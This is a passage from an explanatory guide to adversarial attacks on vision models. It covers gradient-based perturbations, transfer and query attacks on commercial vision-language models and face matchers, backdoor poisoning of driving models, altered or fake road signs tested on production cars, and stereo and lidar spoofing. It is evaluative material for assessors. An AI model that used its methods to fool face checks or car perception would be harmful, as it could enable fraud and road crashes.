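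Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If each pixel's value moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The attacker's changes shift the score a hundred times as much because they all move it in the same direction. A model can therefore work well despite dirt, rain and cheap cameras and still fail against an attacker who knows which direction to change each pixel.

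*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar contrast in real networks. When random noise made pictures of handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, the model still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large made a small neural network get every digit wrong.

### From weights to gradients

A neural network passes an image through many layers, and the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others, so no pixel has a single fixed weight. For any particular image, however, we can calculate for each pixel how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. These numbers form the gradient, which plays the same role as the weights in the linear model.

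Developers train a network by using gradients to adjust its learned parameters, θ, while keeping the images fixed. The adjustments reduce a loss, J(θ, x, y), which is a number that grows as the model's answer for image x gets further from the correct label y. An attacker uses the same standard software to change the image instead, increasing the loss while θ stays fixed.

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. They looked for the smallest change r that would make the model give image x + r a label of their choice, while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation method. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was difficult to see but made the network misclassify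 the image. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered images "ostrich".

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets how much each pixel's value changes. For the linear stop-sign model, the formula darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, as described earlier.

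With ε at 0.25, the method made one network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed a network's label for an ordinary photograph with an ε of only 0.007. Staff at the bank review only doubtful scores, so they would not check errors made with such high confidence.

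It is less certain that the linear sum explains why neural networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, on the assumption that the networks in use behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by tracing how a network's output changed between normal images and their adversarial versions. The output should have changed along a straight line if the explanation were right, but it bent more often in the attack direction than in random directions. NIST's terminology guide (2025) mentions a rival explanation, that models rely on patterns that help predict the label but don't correspond to anything people perceive.

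The dispute has little effect on attackers. If the network's response is not linear, they can take a small step, recalculate the gradient and step again, returning any pixel that exceeds the limit to within it. The worked example still helps explain why tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't reliably predict exactly how large a change a given network will withstand.

### Attacking a model from outside

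The gradient formula requires θ, which a carmaker or bank normally keeps secret. Without it, attackers can compute the image on another model or learn from the target model's outputs. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, observed in a 2020 note that attackers generally need less effort when they have more access to the model. In the cases it knew of, attacks took between seconds and weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

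A transfer attack, computed on a substitute model, can work because models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, even when they learned from different examples. Szegedy and colleagues found this in 2013, but the effect varied with the pair of small models they tested. Between 2% and 87% of the images made for one model also fooled the other.

Attackers improve their odds by using several substitute models at once. A change that fools five different models is more likely to exploit something they have in common, and so to fool a sixth. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five openly available models, each of which turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers altered a source picture until its numbers were close to those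 of an unrelated target picture in all five models, while changing no pixel by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

In August 2026, they submitted 1,000 of these pictures to each of five commercial vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The success rate averaged 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier method averaged 45.2%. In a smaller test on six older commercial models, compressing the pictures as JPEGs, as many upload systems do, reduced the success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

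These are high rates for models whose internals the researchers couldn't see, but the task was easier than opening a bank account. The models only had to describe each picture in up to 25 words. A picture counted as a success if another AI model rated the description at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to a description of the target picture. The researchers also controlled every pixel, which someone who injects images at the bank might be able to do but someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't. The result is strong evidence that keeping a model's internals secret isn't enough to protect it if it takes in digital images, but much weaker evidence about cars.

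A query attack usually leaves a trace at the target, while preparing a transfer attack does not. If the target returns a score, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the score changes. Estimating a single gradient by changing 10,000 pixels one at a time would take about 10,000 queries. More efficient methods change many pixels together, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

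If the target returns only a label, such as "accepted" or "rejected", the attacker has to find the boundary between the two answers and work along it. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), this can take tens of thousands of very similar queries. A bank would notice 30,000 account applications with nearly the same selfie, but it is easier to send that many queries to a commercial face-matching service. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists a limit of 20 requests a minute for the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face and a default of 10 a second for paying customers. Sending 30,000 queries would take 25 hours at the free rate and 50 minutes at the paid rate.

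Attacks on face matching now need far fewer queries. Most earlier score-based attacks used between 4,000 and 50,000. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, used 100 to produce face images that Amazon's Rekognition service accepted as the target person in 92.8% of cases, with the confidence threshold set to 99 out of 100, the minimum Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded 13.9% of the time at a threshold of 90. Raising the threshold is therefore not enough to stop this kind of attack.

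The attacker needs to see the score for each comparison with the target's enrolled face. Banks don't normally show applicants these scores, but a bank that did, perhaps to help honest customers take better selfies, would give fraudsters the information they need. A bank may also check that the applicant is a live person, which this test did not include.

An attacker who can't see the bank's scores may be able to get similar ones by paying to use the same commercial face matcher. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports using this kind of access, which anyone can buy, to prepare "master faces", images that match unusually many people. Within 5 to 30 login attempts, these faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as ordinary strangers' faces when the matcher was set to confuse two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons.

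The absolute risk for one account is still small. At that setting, a stranger with 30 attempts has about a 0.03% chance of success, and 9.5 times that is less than 0.3%. The risk would matter more to a company with millions of accounts that a fraudster could try in turn. The method also suits logins better than account opening, where a fraudster can choose or doctor the document that his face has to match. But the preparation happens in a paying customer's account at the supplier, where the bank can't see it.

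To query the car, an attacker must show it a physical sign or a screen, and the only response may be a symbol on the dashboard. Thousands of queries would be tedious, though possible for someone with a test track and an assistant. This is one reason to expect attackers to prepare on a substitute model and use the real car mainly to check the result.

### Making a printed pattern work

An image computed pixel by pixel to fool a model may no longer fool it after someone prints the image and a camera photographs it. The printer changes the colours, the camera adds noise, and the object appears at a different size and angle from those used in the calculation. A stop sign looks nine times as wide from 5 metres as from 45, so it covers about 81 times as many pixels. Fine details that fool the model up close will blur together at a distance.

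Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the viewing conditions in the calculation. They chose the altered object x′ that maximises

E over t [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is one viewing condition, such as a certain distance, angle and brightness, and t(x′) is what the camera would record under that condition. P is the probability the model gives to the label the attacker wants. The second term subtracts a penalty based on d, the visible difference between the altered object and the original, x. λ sets how much the attacker cares about being inconspicuous. E is the average over all viewing conditions. Since there are infinitely many, the computer draws a random sample of them at each step, calculates the average gradient and adjusts the pattern.

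Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle only twice. They also made a baseball with a pattern designed to get it labelled an espresso, which worked in 59 of 100 photographs. Without the patterns, the classifier had recognised both objects correctly.

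A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. In simulations, patterns for three-dimensional objects seen from all sides had to differ from the originals about a hundred times as much as patterns for flat images, by the researchers' measure of colour difference. Patterns that work in the street therefore tend to be visible, though people may mistake them for graffiti or wear.

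The turtle is good evidence that a physical object can fool a model from many angles, but its classifier was an easier target than a car's vision system. The researchers knew the classifier's internals, and it only had to label a picture, not find the object in a busy street first. In Evtimov and colleagues' video tests, the effect of physical attacks varied greatly from frame to frame. An attack's average success across distances can also hide its failure just before the car has to brake, as the 2023 stop-sign simulation showed.

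An attacker applying for a bank account can choose the room, the lighting and the distance to the phone, and he can sit still, so his pattern has to work under only a narrow range of conditions. NIST reports that researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* describes a wearable patch that researchers optimised on one face model and that also worked on another. An applicant may be able to wear glasses without arousing suspicion, but a liveness check may still catch the pattern.

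### Tampering with what the model learns

Unlike the attacks described so far, data poisoning changes the model itself by altering the examples it learns from. A crude version makes the model worse, which its developers are likely to notice when they test it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

NIST dates the first backdoor attack on image models to 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels, so the model learned to give the false label to any picture containing the patch. Others have since used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. A face matcher with such a backdoor might accept anyone wearing the trigger earrings.

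An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into the developer's computers. *CBV*, a 2026 study of backdoors in vision-language models, describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and waits for developers to download it. The poisoned pictures look natural and carry correct labels, so a person checking them one by one would probably find nothing wrong.

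*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports such a backdoor in a vision-language model for driving. The researchers poisoned 2.5% of the training data, using graffiti in the picture and a change of language in the text as triggers. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average, with no false positives. Graffiti is a practical trigger because it is common on streets and people are unlikely to report it. But paint alone might not be enough if the attacker also had to control the text.

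In a set of a million pictures, 2.5% is 25,000. An attacker would find it difficult to slip that many into footage recorded by a carmaker's own vehicles, but much easier to poison the same share of a smaller specialised dataset that the carmaker downloaded for the last stage of training. Some attacks also seem to need a minimum share of poisoned data. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three kinds of backdoor on an open vision-language model and found that none worked when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. At 1%, the paper's method detected 97% of the inputs containing a trigger. These figures come from one model and one task, so a developer shouldn't treat 0.1% as a safe amount.

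A malicious supplier can deliver a model that already contains the backdoor, so it is not limited by how much training data it can poison. NIST describes some backdoors designed to survive when the buyer retrains the last few layers on clean data, and others hidden in the model's structure. A bank that tests a purchased face matcher on 10,000 honest customers could measure its accuracy correctly and still miss the backdoor, because probably none of them would present the trigger.

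## Judging whether altered road signs fool real cars

Researchers have tested altered road signs since 2017, at first on image classifiers and later on production cars. The signs have fooled cars much less consistently than classifiers, largely because a car has many chances to detect a sign and may store what it detects.

### From a classifier to a test track

The best-known altered sign is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a sticker pattern to make a classifier label the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They averaged over viewing conditions, much like the makers of the rifle turtle, and confined the pattern to patches that could pass for graffiti. The classifier labeled the unaltered sign correctly every time, but it gave the altered sign the false label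 in all 15 stationary positions photographed and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car.

The researchers attacked a classifier they had built themselves, so they knew all its parameters. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so the classifier never had to locate it in a street scene. With looser, partly random crops, the classifier gave the false label in about 70% of cases. The moving camera was a phone on a car travelling at up to 20 mph, and no system in the car responded to the sign.

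The 15 positions were all within 40 feet (12 metres) of the sign. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it should start braking before it reaches any of them. The drive-by test is more informative because it started at 250 feet (76 metres), but its single overall rate doesn't show how well the stickers worked at each distance.

Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, presented the result in Fortune as a preview of how such cars could go wrong. Another group replied with a paper titled for its conclusion, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector has to find the sign as well as label it, so the attacker faces a different problem. The sticker team soon adapted its method to fool a detector too, but that left open whether the method would work on a car.

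In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues from Harman's automotive security unit tested altered speed-limit signs on a car at a track in the Negev desert. They had no access to the internals of the car's sign reader. They generated about 1,500 altered signs using their own classifiers, then displayed the signs on a television in front of a camera connected to a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled that classifier from more than 90% of the angles at which it could read the original. The team printed some of these at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

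About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The team had already discarded most of its candidates, so the 40% overstates the chance that an altered sign will work. But an attacker can discard failures too and needs only one sign that works, so the consistency over many laps is more worrying than the 40%.

The percentage also depends on what the team counted as success. Some signs made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, and the team counted these as successes. If the reader showed nothing, they counted a failure, although someone trying to hide a speed limit would want that result.

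*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes stickers that made the Mobileye cameras in two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers until only a two-inch strip of black tape on the 3 was left. The cameras still misread the sign, so the attack no longer needed a computed pattern. The cruise control began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before the car reached that speed.

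This happened only when the driver switched on cruise control in a way that adopted the speed limit the car had read. A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car withstood the attack in a very limited test. McAfee called the work "highly academic". According to Fortune (2020), Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. But neither company had announced plans to fix the older cameras, so cars already on the road remained vulnerable.

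### Thirty combinations on four cars

These tests showed that some production cars could be fooled, but not how common such cars were. Wang and colleagues investigated this in a study of commercial sign readers presented in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five models, from the 2023 and 2024 model years: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which four they used or which result belongs to which car.

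One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, making five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tried three published hiding attacks on each pairing: a version of the RP2 sticker attack adapted to detectors, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two substitute models and ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

The altered sign worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The same attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% when transferred to unfamiliar models in the original papers. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the car that read both kinds of sign.

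The original results poorly predicted which attacks would work on these four cars. FTE had transferred best, at 89.8%, and had fooled an unidentified production car in its own paper's tests, but it fooled none of the four. RP2 had transferred worst, at 18.9%, but one of its signs fooled one car every time, so a commercial sign reader can evidently be easier to fool than an academic one.

Every combination either always worked or never did, so 6.67% is not the chance that an altered sign fools a passing car. An attacker who could rent the target car model and try six altered signs on it would keep the one that worked. Counted this way, one of the five car-and-sign pairings (20%) was vulnerable, and the right altered sign fooled that car every time under the test conditions. The 6.67% is more relevant to a saboteur who puts up one sign without knowing which cars will pass.

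The failures are also weak evidence that a sign has no effect, because a sign that worked 63% of the time would still fail three runs in a row in one test out of 20. "No effect" therefore means only that the attack was unreliable, and it might still work occasionally. Wang and colleagues say they stopped at three runs because these already took more than two hours per car, and the sunlight would have changed if they had continued much longer.

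The tests took place on the roof of a car park, where the speed limit was 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over two seconds on our 30 mph street. The extra time to detect each sign probably made the hiding attacks look less effective than they would be in traffic.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the sign's symbol failed to appear on the dashboard when the driver needed it. This is closer to real driving than checking labels on single frames, but it doesn't show whether any of the cars would have braked. Map data can't explain the failures, because no map included the temporary signs on a car park roof.

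Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested only four models. Their university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that such attacks could hide signs from some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others, but the car tests included only hiding attacks.

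### What the cars stored

To test whether the cars stored signs, the researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run, while the fourth had lost it within 20 seconds. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes a place rather than until a time limit runs out.

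Because the car stores the signs it detects, hiding a sign is harder and creating a false one is easier. The gap widens as the car gets more chances to detect the sign. With 20 independent moments instead of ten, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds in 12% of approaches, while one with a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds in 88%.

The moments in a real approach are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and low sun may wash out the pattern the whole way. If the 20 moments behaved like four independent blocks of five, the hiding attack would succeed 66% of the time and the appearing attack 34%. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, the success rates would be 90% and 10%.

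An attack that hides a sign from a car is less likely to work for a whole approach if its success rate varies from moment to moment, even if the average stays the same. For example, an attack that always works at 19 moments and never works at the twentieth has an average success rate of 95%, but a car that remembers the signs it has detected will register this one on every approach.

Wang and colleagues deal with this by using a separate success rate for each distance band. If a car travelling at speed v needs t seconds to store a sign, every stretch of v · t metres gives it one chance to do so. Over a detection distance d there are d/(vt) chances, which the researchers spread evenly over n bands. With k = d/(nvt), the estimated success rates are:

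hiding = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

appearing = 1 − (1 − g₁)ᵏ × (1 − g₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − gₙ)ᵏ

Here f and g are the measured success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks in each band. If a car needs a full second to store a sign, an ordinary approach gives it about two to five chances, far fewer than the 20 in the simple example. The formulas still multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the results on different stretches of road are independent.

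The researchers applied the hiding formula to attacks on the models those attacks were designed for. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and, because they didn't know the exact storage time, over storage times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Average over distance bands | Weakest band | Estimate with storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
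| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores signs is likely to detect and store the sign at that closer range, which defeats the attack. The estimated success rate also depends heavily on how long the car needs to store a sign. For RP2 over 30 metres at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 15% if the car needs a full second, but about 2% if it needs half a second.

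Storage can reverse the ranking of two attacks. When the researchers transferred SIB to six other models, its hiding version succeeded more often in single frames than its appearing version. With storage included, the estimated success rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

Storage probably doesn't explain all 28 failures, though. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six altered stop signs, while two of them fooled a car that did store signs. Some sign readers must be harder to fool with these patterns. Wang and colleagues could not establish why the fooled car was vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have set it up to avoid false alarms, or that its model may be old because new designs take years to reach production.

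For an attack that changes one sign into another, such as 35 mph into 85, the effect of the car's storage of sign readings depends on a design choice the researchers didn't test. The attack has to work at a distance if the car keeps its first reading, and close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones.

### Detecting the sign too late

The storage formula counts a hiding attack as failed even if the car detects the sign only at the last moment. But a car travelling at 30 mph that first detects a stop sign from 7 metres away can't stop at the line. The formula may therefore overstate how hard it is to cause a crash by hiding a sign.

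The 2023 simulation by Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether the car crossed the stop line. None of the published attacks made the car cross it. The researchers then made two changes to how they computed the attacks.

They first weighted sign sizes by how often a car's camera would record them. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the picture with size s = Lf/D, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has roughly size s is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records many more frames of a sign when it is distant and looks small than when it is close and looks large. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally, so much of their tuning was for sizes that appear only briefly.

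The other change was to ignore distances that couldn't affect the outcome. These included distances shorter than the braking distance, where detection comes too late, and distances so long that the detector would miss even an unaltered sign. On average, correcting the sizes alone raised the violation rate by about 20 percentage points, and restricting the distances alone raised it by about 28. Together they produced the rise of around 70 points mentioned earlier.

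The redesigned attack worked much more often at higher speeds. Against the detector YOLO v5, it made the car run the stop sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph (after a further adjustment to the pattern), 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign looks smaller and the altered pattern works better. Passing a test at 25 mph is therefore poor evidence that a car is safe at 35 mph.

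The redesigned attack is the strongest evidence here that hiding a sign could cause a violation, but it had advantages that a real attacker would lack. The researchers knew the detector's internals. Their simulation deleted detections at random, at the rates measured for each distance, so it treated neighbouring frames as independent. The simulated tracker also dropped a sign after missing it for a set number of frames, whereas three of the four production cars kept the sign in memory until they passed it.

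A car with that kind of storage would need to detect the sign only briefly at a safe distance, so the violation rate would probably be lower, although the simulation doesn't show by how much. Wang and colleagues left the redesigned attack out of their later tests on cars because they had not shown that it transferred to other models.

### False signs on two production cars

Appearing attacks have been more successful against recent cars. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* (2021) reports an early example, in which a sign projected from a drone made a commercial driver-assistance camera issue false notifications.

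In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues tested printed posters on two production cars from leading brands. They used an image generator to make pictures that a detector would label as a road sign but that people would take for a logo or street art. The posters were meant to make the cars report a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's stored signs between runs. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

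The attack exploits the fact that people recognise a stop sign largely by the word on it, while detectors rely more on shape and colour. When Ma and colleagues removed the word from their pictures, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector detected one in 82% of images. Producing an attack took 27 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

This is consistent with the prediction that storage makes appearing attacks easier but doesn't confirm it, because the attack was new and the sign types were mostly different from those in the 2025 hiding tests. The fake speed limit also worked on the researchers' own detector in more than 96% of frames at every light level they tried, so it hardly needed storage to succeed.

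The 97% figure refers to what the cars displayed. The evidence that a car would brake comes from a simulation, in which a fake stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs and three older appearing attacks caused none. The older patterns worked only at short range, too late to influence the simulated car's decisions. The researchers didn't test the fake stop sign on a production car, partly because one of their two cars couldn't read stop signs. They also acknowledge that two sign readers and two sign types are too few to generalise from.

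The posters were also conspicuous to some people. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought they might see such an image in daily life. An attacker could get much the same reading from a car with an ordinary counterfeit sign, but human drivers would notice it and might report it.

On this evidence, an assessor of our example car should worry more about false signs than about hidden ones. A false speed limit or stop sign could make the car brake sharply in front of following traffic, which is less dramatic than running a stop sign but still dangerous. This ranking could change if someone showed that the redesigned hiding attack also works on production cars.

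Infrared attacks may be harder to notice because cameras can record infrared patterns that people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) shone an infrared torch through a printed film onto traffic signs. The equipment cost less than $50, and the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, including in tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack only works on cameras without an infrared filter, and the attacker needs the recognition model's scores to design the pattern. The researchers argue that many modern cars lack such filters, so the need for scores may be the greater obstacle.

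### What to ask about a claimed attack

An assessor should first check how the system handled the unaltered sign. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested 27 driving programs in a simulator and found only one that stopped properly at ordinary stop signs and kept driving when there was none. If any of the others had run an altered sign, that would not have shown that the alteration was the cause. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which puts a rotating infrared display in front of signs, also tested the display with its lights off. Both classifiers still read the 30 km/h sign correctly in every image, so the device wasn't merely blocking their view.

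Distances in tests with small printed signs don't carry over to the road, because a small print at 5 metres can fill the same number of pixels as a full-size sign much further away. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports physical tests with signs printed on A4 paper. It also measures classifiers, so its success rates are weak evidence of whether a car would find the sign, store it or brake.

The assessor should find out what counted as success in each test, which could be a wrong label in one frame, a wrong symbol on the dashboard or a change in the car's movement. Among the production-car tests described here, only McAfee's recorded the car changing speed. The others are good evidence about sign readers, but a manufacturer would still have to show how its car responds to a false reading.

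For a hiding attack, the most useful figure is the lowest success rate in any distance band beyond the car's braking distance at the speed it will travel. For an appearing attack, it is the highest success rate in any band that leaves the car time to react. Researchers who report only an average should be able to calculate both figures from the same recordings. The assessor also needs to know how long the car stores a detected sign, which can be measured with an ordinary sign and a stopwatch, as Wang and colleagues did.

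The assessor should also consider how the researchers found the sign that worked. If they knew the model's internals, the assessor should ask for a test on a system they had no access to. If they tried 1,500 signs and reported the best few, the assessor should ask whether an attacker could carry out the same search, but shouldn't dismiss the result just because most of the signs failed.

Finally, the assessor should ask which camera and software version the researchers tested, and how many cars still use them. In McAfee's limited test, the tape did not fool the newer camera, but 2016 cars with the older one remained vulnerable.

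## Judging the whole driving system, from sensors to language models

Besides reading signs, a driving system has to measure the distance to objects, choose a path and follow it. An attacker can interfere with all of these tasks without altering a sign. Researchers have shown most such attacks only in simulation or on model cars, but a few have worked on full-size vehicles.

### Measuring distance with two cameras

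A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. A stereo system gets round this by using two cameras a fixed distance B apart. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the closer it is, the bigger the difference. If the difference is d pixels and the cameras' focal length is f pixels, the distance to the object is:

Z = fB/d

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes tests with cameras 0.3 metres apart, a common spacing in self-driving systems. If we assume a focal length of 1,000 pixels for illustration, the back of a van 15 metres ahead would shift by 20 pixels between the two pictures.

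The hard part is finding d. The software takes a small area of the left picture and searches along the same row of the right picture for the best match. A door handle matches in only one place, but regular stripes match in several. If the stripes on the van repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 10, 20 and 30 pixels all fit about equally well, and these correspond to distances of 30, 15 and 10 metres.

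These errors persist as the car approaches, because the stripes and the shift grow in the picture at the same rate. For stripes that repeat every w metres on a surface facing the cameras, the possible answers are:

Z′ = Z · B/(B + nw)

Here n is any whole number that keeps the result positive, and n = 0 gives the true distance. Stripes that repeat every 15 centimetres would make the distance appear to be two thirds of its true value, or twice that value, at any range. To choose the stripes, an attacker needs to know how far apart the cameras are but nothing about the model's parameters.

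The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns misled every type of stereo sensor, algorithm and AI model the researchers tried. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site, but the announcement doesn't give the attack's success rate or the speeds at which it worked.

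Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. Testers should therefore find this weakness more easily in ordinary test drives than one triggered by a computed sticker pattern, which almost never occurs by chance.

A simple repeated pattern may not be enough to fool software that estimates distance. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with such a pattern stood 7 metres away, and the software put it at 7.1 metres. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats caused much larger errors, and the improved patch also fooled a commercial depth camera.

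Stereo attacks can also hide an object. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers a whole vehicle and makes the vehicle's estimated depth blend into the background. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real stereo pictures. They then ran a full set of perception software on the results. The software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths, but no real car followed those paths.

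### Fooling lidar

Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels 15 metres and back in 100 nanoseconds, so an echo after that time produces a point 15 metres away. The sensor repeats this in many directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

An attacker with a laser of the right wavelength can send pulses that a lidar sensor records as echoes. To make a false point appear 5 metres closer than a real one, the attacker has to make the pulse arrive about 33 nanoseconds before the real echo. Removing an object takes less precise timing, because the attacker can flood the sensor with pulses until it loses the real echoes. Many newer lidar units send pulses in a timing pattern that false echoes are unlikely to match.

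That protection is incomplete. In work presented in 2025, researchers attacked the lidar of a car driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. An infrared camera located the sensor, and an automatic aiming system kept the laser pointed at it. They could hide objects even from units with patterned pulses, provided they knew how the unit timed its scans. The attack requires specialist equipment and a clear line of sight, so it is much harder to carry out than putting up a poster.

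There are cheaper methods. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors, which need no electronics. A mirror deflects the pulse towards another object, and the lidar either places that object behind the mirror or gets no echo. *Invisible but Detected*, by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, exploits the empty area behind a real object, where the object blocks pulses. Detectors learn to associate these shadows with objects, so a shadow with nothing in front of it can produce a false detection. The researchers report results at distances of 1 to 14 metres. At 30 mph, a false object that first appears 14 metres ahead is already within the braking distance, so a car that treated it as real would brake as hard as it could.

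The most serious result on a real vehicle required malicious software inside the lidar. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) tested such malware on a military-style autonomous vehicle running its normal production software. A light signal from about 30 metres away activated the malware, which altered the lidar's point cloud. When the malware cut off the points, the vehicle made an emergency stop that looked like an ordinary fault. When it added phantom obstacles, the vehicle swerved and abandoned its mission. When it removed a real obstacle from the point cloud, the vehicle drove into that obstacle.

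The signal carried only an activation key, so the attacker at the roadside didn't need the precise timing that laser spoofing requires. But someone first had to get the malware into the sensor. For a carmaker, the attack is mainly a reason to check suppliers and sensor updates.

### Tape on the sensor

An attacker can also permanently alter what a camera or lidar sees by putting a particular kind of tape over it. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes this method, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026 in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. Laskov gives no success rates and doesn't say whether the researchers tried it on a moving car, so his account shows only that the method exists.

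Tape has one practical advantage over an altered sign. It travels with the car and affects everything the sensor records, while a sign affects a car for a few seconds. But the attacker has to touch the car, and the tape stays there as evidence. A taxi company that cleans its sensors every day would probably find it quickly, but Laskov points out that private owners rarely check their sensors for tape.

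### Driving in a closed loop

A test on recorded video can't show what happens after a mistake. When a car on the road drifts left, the drift changes what its camera records next, and its software may correct the drift or make it worse. Researchers call this a closed loop, because each decision affects the input to the next one. They usually study it in simulators, where a crash injures no one.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, used cameras but not lidar. The researchers knew the parameters of each program's image model but could not alter any other part of the program.

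A computed patch on the road stopped all three cars. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, so TCP wasn't just reacting to something odd on the road.

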